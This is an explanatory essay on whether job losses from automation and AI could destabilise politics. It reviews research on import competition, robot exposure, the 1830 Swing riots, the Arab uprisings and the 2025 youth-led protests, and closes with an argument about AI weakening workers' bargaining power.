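| Outcome | Period | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of electing a Republican to Congress | 2002–2010 | +11.8 points |
| Republican share of the congressional vote | 2002–2010 | No clear change |
| Turnout of registered voters | 2002–2010 | +2.6 points |
| Fox News's share of the cable news audience | 2004–2012 | About +5 points |
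| Republican share of the presidential vote | 2000–2008 | +0.9 points |

A party can win more seats without winning more votes. If Republicans go from 49% to 51% in one district and from 65% to 63% in another of the same size, they gain a seat while their total vote stays the same. Autor and colleagues found signs of this pattern, with Republicans gaining in competitive districts and losing ground in safe ones. The estimate of 11.8 points is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 23 points.

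Import competition helped conservative Republicans in majority-white areas and liberal Democrats in areas where most residents were not white. It hurt moderate Democrats in both. Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive" and warn that dividing the data by race raises the risk of finding patterns by chance.

Chinese imports grew fastest in the years after 2001, but they had little effect on which party won seats in Congress until 2010. If AI follows the same pattern, several elections with little political change after a wave of job losses wouldn't show that voters had accepted the losses.

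None of this is instability by the definition above. Higher turnout even suggests that unhappy voters still thought elections were worth their time. The politicians they elect might later weaken the courts or refuse to leave office, but these studies don't test that.

### From votes to distrust

Comparing places can hide differences between the people who live in them, because a robot may benefit an engineer and harm a welder in the same town. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig therefore estimated individual voters' exposure to robots in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015 (*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, 2021).

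A person's current job is a poor guide to their exposure to automation, since a welder who lost his job to a robot may now be a security guard. Anelli and colleagues therefore used personal characteristics and older employment patterns to predict which job each person would probably have had before robots spread. They combined this prediction with how easy those jobs are to automate and how quickly each person's country was adopting robots. People with higher exposure were more likely to support the radical right, even after adjusting for hostility to immigrants, worries about status, traditional values and exposure to globalization.

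In a working-paper version of their study, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig also found that people more exposed to robots were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics. This is the most direct evidence linking automation to distrust. But people can be dissatisfied with how democracy works without wanting to replace it, and those who feel powerless may stay at home rather than riot.

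It is less clear why the reaction helped the right in particular. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig suspects that the decline of labor unions is part of the reason, but his team was still collecting the data to test this.

### People who keep their jobs

Other occupations can shrink the way call centers do, mainly through weaker hiring, while many of their workers stay until they retire. *The Declining Middle* (Kurer, 2020) studied the politics of such workers, using surveys that followed the same people over time in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. These workers had routine jobs, meaning office and factory jobs with well-defined procedures. Such jobs employ about 25–30% of workers in rich democracies.

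Kurer found that support for right-wing populist parties came from a sense of falling behind, rather than from unemployment or poverty. Routine workers who kept their jobs worried about their place in society, which made promises to restore an older social order more attractive to them. Those who lost their jobs were more likely to respond with economic demands.

*Who Is Left Behind?* measures people's position in the income distribution and finds that losing ground relative to others, as distinct from getting poorer, drives radical-right voting. If a clerk's pay rises by 1% a year after inflation while everyone else's rises by 2%, after 20 years the clerk can buy 22% more than before but has fallen 18% behind everyone else. Unemployment and poverty statistics would not show this relative decline.

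AI could have large political effects before it displaces many people, and angry voters could outnumber the workers who are laid off. Kurer suggests that ordinary welfare policy may do little to weaken right-wing populism, which makes sense if many of its supporters have jobs and so don't qualify for help.

### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

The clearest case of machines contributing to violence is the Swing riots in rural England. Threshing, which separates grain from husks, provided up to half of a farm laborer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. The riots began in Kent in August 1830 and numbered more than 3,000. Laborers burned barns, attacked officials and broke machines.

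In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used old newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to find out which parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without.

Machines might have been more common in places that were already restless, or farmers might have avoided buying them there, so Caprettini and Voth compared parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers grew less often on heavy clay. Parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830, but about as much unrest as other parishes in earlier decades.

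Using the soil data, they estimate that each additional machine caused more than six riots. That figure is probably too high, because the records miss most machines. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertisements mentioning a machine. If that proportion is typical, there were about nine machines for every one recorded, and the estimate drops to roughly 0.7 riots per machine.

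The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, where laborers could more easily find other work. It was stronger where landowners had fenced off more of the common land on which poor families used to keep animals. These comparisons are less reliable because they don't use the soil data, but they fit the view that displacement is most dangerous when people have no other way to support themselves.

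Machines were only one of several causes of the riots. The harvest had also been poor, and news had arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, saying that someone will always start a fire, so the question is why conditions allowed it to spread.

The government survived, the army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Two years later Parliament passed the Great Reform Act, which extended the vote, mostly to middle-class men rather than farm laborers. Caprettini and Voth cite research that links this reform to the unrest.

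Violence on this scale has been rare since. Frey and colleagues point out that telephone operators, railroad telegraphers and dockworkers all lost jobs to machines in twentieth-century America, but at a time when most workers could move into better-paid work. British workers had waited much longer for the benefits of mechanization. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% but real wages by only 14%.

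### Education without good jobs

The Arab uprisings began in December 2010, when a Tunisian fruit vendor set himself on fire to protest his treatment by local officials. Many people believed a false rumor that he was a university graduate, which was plausible because many Tunisian graduates couldn't find work.

Campante and Chor, in *Why was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?*, argue that people are more likely to protest when they have more schooling but poor job prospects. Education gives people skills that are useful in both work and politics. When jobs are scarce or badly paid, people give up less by spending their time on politics.

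If pay halves, a graduate who used to earn $200 a day gives up $100 less in wages by protesting for a day, while a laborer who used to earn $80 gives up only $40 less. This could explain why educated people respond more strongly to a weak job market, even if they are no angrier than others. Voting takes little time, so lost pay has much less effect on whether people vote.

Survey data from 40 countries fit this account. People with at least some secondary education were more willing to demonstrate in countries where schooling had expanded quickly, but only if unemployment was also high. Voting showed no such clear pattern. In a related paper, *'The People Want the Fall of the Regime'*, Campante and Chor also found that rising education combined with a weak economy helps predict leadership changes.

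However, a change of leader can be normal. The table covers countries where both unemployment and gains in schooling were above the world median. The democracy score runs from 0 to 10.

| | Middle East | Other regions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of countries | 8 | 19 |
| Average democracy score, 2005–2009 | 1.1 | 8.3 |
| Countries that changed leader, 2005–2009 | 2 | 13 |

Similar pressures may therefore lead to an election defeat in a democracy and an uprising in a dictatorship. Campante and Chor caution that they haven't shown that schooling and unemployment cause political change. They also named two countries outside the region that might face trouble, Kazakhstan and China. Kazakhstan had deadly unrest about a decade later, in January 2022, after fuel prices rose. China has not had an uprising.

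The grievances in Egypt were mainly economic. In a poll taken soon after President Mubarak resigned in 2011, 64% of those who said they had joined the protests gave low living standards or a lack of jobs as their main reason, while 19% named a lack of democracy. Most of these people had never had good jobs, so the uprising is better evidence about what happens when people can't get good jobs than when they lose them. That makes it relevant to AI, whose clearest effect on employment so far is that firms hire fewer young people into jobs exposed to it.

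### The youth-led protests of 2025

Young people led large protests in several developing countries in 2025. The protests' immediate causes had little to do with technology, and their outcomes differed greatly from country to country.

| Country | What set off the protests | What happened to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Housing allowances for members of parliament, then the death of a ride-hailing driver | The president stayed, cut some of the lawmakers' benefits and replaced several ministers |
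| Nepal | A ban on social media, and anger about corruption | The prime minister resigned |
| Madagascar | Water and power cuts | The army took power |
| Morocco | Poor hospitals and schools while the state was paying for football stadiums | The government stayed and promised more spending on health and education |

Indonesia's protests are the most relevant to displaced workers. They began in Jakarta in late August over an allowance of 50 million rupiah a month (about $3,000) for each member of parliament, nearly ten times the city's minimum wage. On August 28, a police armored vehicle ran over and killed Affan Kurniawan, a 21-year-old motorcycle driver for a ride-hailing app. The protests then spread across the country, and many other drivers joined.

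Activists and online influencers listed 25 demands. Most concerned the police, the army, corruption and lawmakers' privileges, but some were for decent wages for workers, including ride-hailing drivers, and for emergency measures to prevent mass layoffs. So insecure work was part of what people were angry about, though AI wasn't on the list.

Automation may have made matters slightly worse by reducing the number of office jobs, but there are much simpler explanations. Indonesia had a shortage of secure formal jobs long before language models, and unemployment figures are a poor guide to underemployment in such countries. The protesters in Madagascar wanted running water. Anyone who attributes these protests to AI would need to show at least that they were larger where AI had reduced hiring.

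The protests show how ride-hailing could matter politically if it absorbs many displaced workers. Drivers spend their days on the street, know each other through chat groups and can gather within minutes. They also have a common opponent in the platform that sets their pay. A laid-off clerk working alone at home lacks these advantages. A sector that keeps unemployment low by taking in displaced workers could therefore also make protest easier to organize.

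### Has AI changed politics yet?

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Similar worries predate today's AI. Frey and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which 72% of Americans feared a future where computers and robots could do more human jobs, and 85% wanted to restrict machines to hazardous work. The polls show that widespread concern needn't lead to a political crisis, but because their questions differ, they don't show that concern has stayed the same.

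Evidence that AI has changed how people vote is much harder to find. The studies above are about robots, imports and threshing machines. The closest to office work is *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated*, which looks at educated people who feel threatened by technology. It challenges the usual view that this group benefits from technological change, and finds that feeling vulnerable affects which parties they prefer, including right-wing populist ones. But feeling vulnerable is different from measured exposure, and people who already distrust the direction of society may be more likely to say they feel vulnerable. In that case, their political views came first.

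Any effect of lost jobs on voting would be hard to detect. If AI cost 1% of voters their jobs, and a fifth of them switched from one major party to the other as a result, the gap between the parties would change by 0.4 points. That would have been enough to change the result in Michigan in 2016, but it is too small to detect in an ordinary opinion poll, which has a margin of error of about 3 points. Kurer's findings suggest the effect could be larger, because people who keep their jobs may change their votes too.

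### Why the same shock can end differently

Unemployment on its own is a poor predictor of political violence. *Do Working Men Rebel?* (Berman, Callen, Felter and Shapiro, 2011) compared districts in Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines and found that those with higher unemployment had fewer attacks on government forces. This may be because checkpoints and other security measures reduce violence but also damage local business. Still, if idle young men were the main cause of insurgency, we would expect more attacks where unemployment was higher.

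Mass unemployment doesn't reliably bring down democracies. Autor and colleagues cite research showing that far-right movements did better in the 1930s in European countries with longer downturns. German democracy collapsed, but the United States, where about a quarter of workers were unemployed in 1933, responded by electing a new president and creating new public programs.

Public support is one reason for such differences. Governments should find this support easier to fund under automation than under import competition, according to Colantone, one of the researchers on European robots. He told Bocconi University that firms which adopt robots tend to be successful and so produce resources that governments could redistribute, whereas imports caused whole industrial districts to decline. As with public services in Europe, redistribution depends on whether the owners of the technology pay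 tax in the country where the jobs disappear.

Support also has to reach people in time. England had a system of poor relief in 1830, but it was under growing strain, and riots still broke out.

**Repression** can stop a protest without removing its cause, as the army did in England, but it can also make unrest worse. In Indonesia, the death of one driver turned a dispute about lawmakers' allowances into a national crisis, and in Nepal, the protests grew much more violent after police shot demonstrators.

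**Emigration** gives unhappy people another option, much as manufacturing towns did for English farm laborers. But it did not keep Nepal stable. Many young Nepalis work abroad and send home money equal to more than a quarter of the country's GDP, yet the government fell within days of protests breaking out. Relatives who stay behind may resent having to depend on jobs abroad. And if AI leads rich countries to need or admit fewer foreign workers, people could lose this option just when they need it most.

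### Would office workers react differently?

Displaced office workers would differ from factory workers in several ways that affect politics, and not all of them point in the same direction.

More educated workers usually take part more in every kind of political activity. They know how to write petitions, speak at meetings and use the courts. If Campante and Chor are right, a fall in graduate pay would also free up more valuable skills for politics than the same percentage fall in laborers' pay.

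Office workers, on the other hand, are harder to organize. When a factory closes, everyone in town knows who lost a job and why. Farm laborers in 1830 could see the machine that had taken their winter work, and could break it. Autor and colleagues think import competition became politically important because its effects were concentrated in particular places and so were easy to recognize. Office workers are scattered across large cities, and many of those whom AI affects will never get an offer. A graduate whose 50 applications fail can't tell whether the cause was AI, interest rates or a weak résumé.

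They may also have more savings and more ways to find other work, at least at first. This would probably delay a reaction rather than prevent it, since savings run out and pay can stay lower for many years, as it did after earlier layoffs.

It is uncertain which parties would gain. The routine workers Kurer studied included clerks as well as factory workers, which gives some reason to expect a similar turn to the populist right. But young graduates in large cities often start out on the left, and could instead support parties that promise public jobs, student debt relief or higher taxes on AI companies. The American results on import competition suggest that the same shock can push different groups in opposite directions.

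The most worrying case is probably a poorer country that has expanded its universities quickly, has few ways to remove leaders peacefully, and was counting on office jobs that AI now does. In a rich democracy with the same job losses, a change of government is more likely than an uprising.

### If the economy needs fewer workers

All of the evidence so far concerns what people do when they are angry. Stephanie Bell and Anton Korinek (2023), in *AI's Economic Peril*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, are concerned with how much power they would have. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

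1. AI reduces the demand for labor, so workers earn less and have less bargaining power.
2. Income and influence shift to the people who own the technology.
3. They use that influence to shape laws and policies in their own favor.
4. Inequality grows further, and democracy weakens with it.

Job loss would erode political stability slowly rather than cause a revolt, and a country could look calm throughout. If workers can't threaten to strike because software would do their jobs, open conflict may even decline.

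The premise that demand for labor will fall is still unproven, and the models of very advanced AI described earlier disagree about wages. But even in Restrepo's more hopeful model, workers end up with a tiny share of income. That might be enough to weaken their political influence, which probably depends on relative wealth as well as on whether people can pay their bills.

History gives some support for the link between bargaining power and democracy. British workers gained little from growth before 1840 and most of them couldn't vote. Reforms in 1867 and 1884 gave many working men the vote, after wages had begun to rise. But wages, literacy and unions all grew in the same period, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

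Oil-producing countries are another test, because their governments can fund themselves from a resource that needs few workers. Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates had no mass protests in the first year of the Arab uprisings. Their rulers could afford to provide jobs and benefits, and their citizens had little say in government. This arrangement is close to the outcome Bell and Korinek fear, and it is politically stable. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and is one of the world's strongest democracies, but it was a democracy before it found oil.

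Displaced workers lose bargaining power at work but keep their votes. Pensioners have no labor to withhold, yet politicians in many rich countries hesitate to cut their benefits because so many of them vote. Displaced workers could have similar influence if they voted together, but the evidence gives some reason for doubt. In Europe, people more exposed to robots felt less able to influence politics, and American evidence suggests that economic shocks can divide voters by race instead of uniting them.

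Bell and Korinek's argument is therefore more convincing for countries where democratic institutions are already weak, or where a few companies come to provide much of the government's revenue. In an established democracy, voters could still tax the owners of AI and share the income, but they would need to do so before those owners gained enough influence to stop them.
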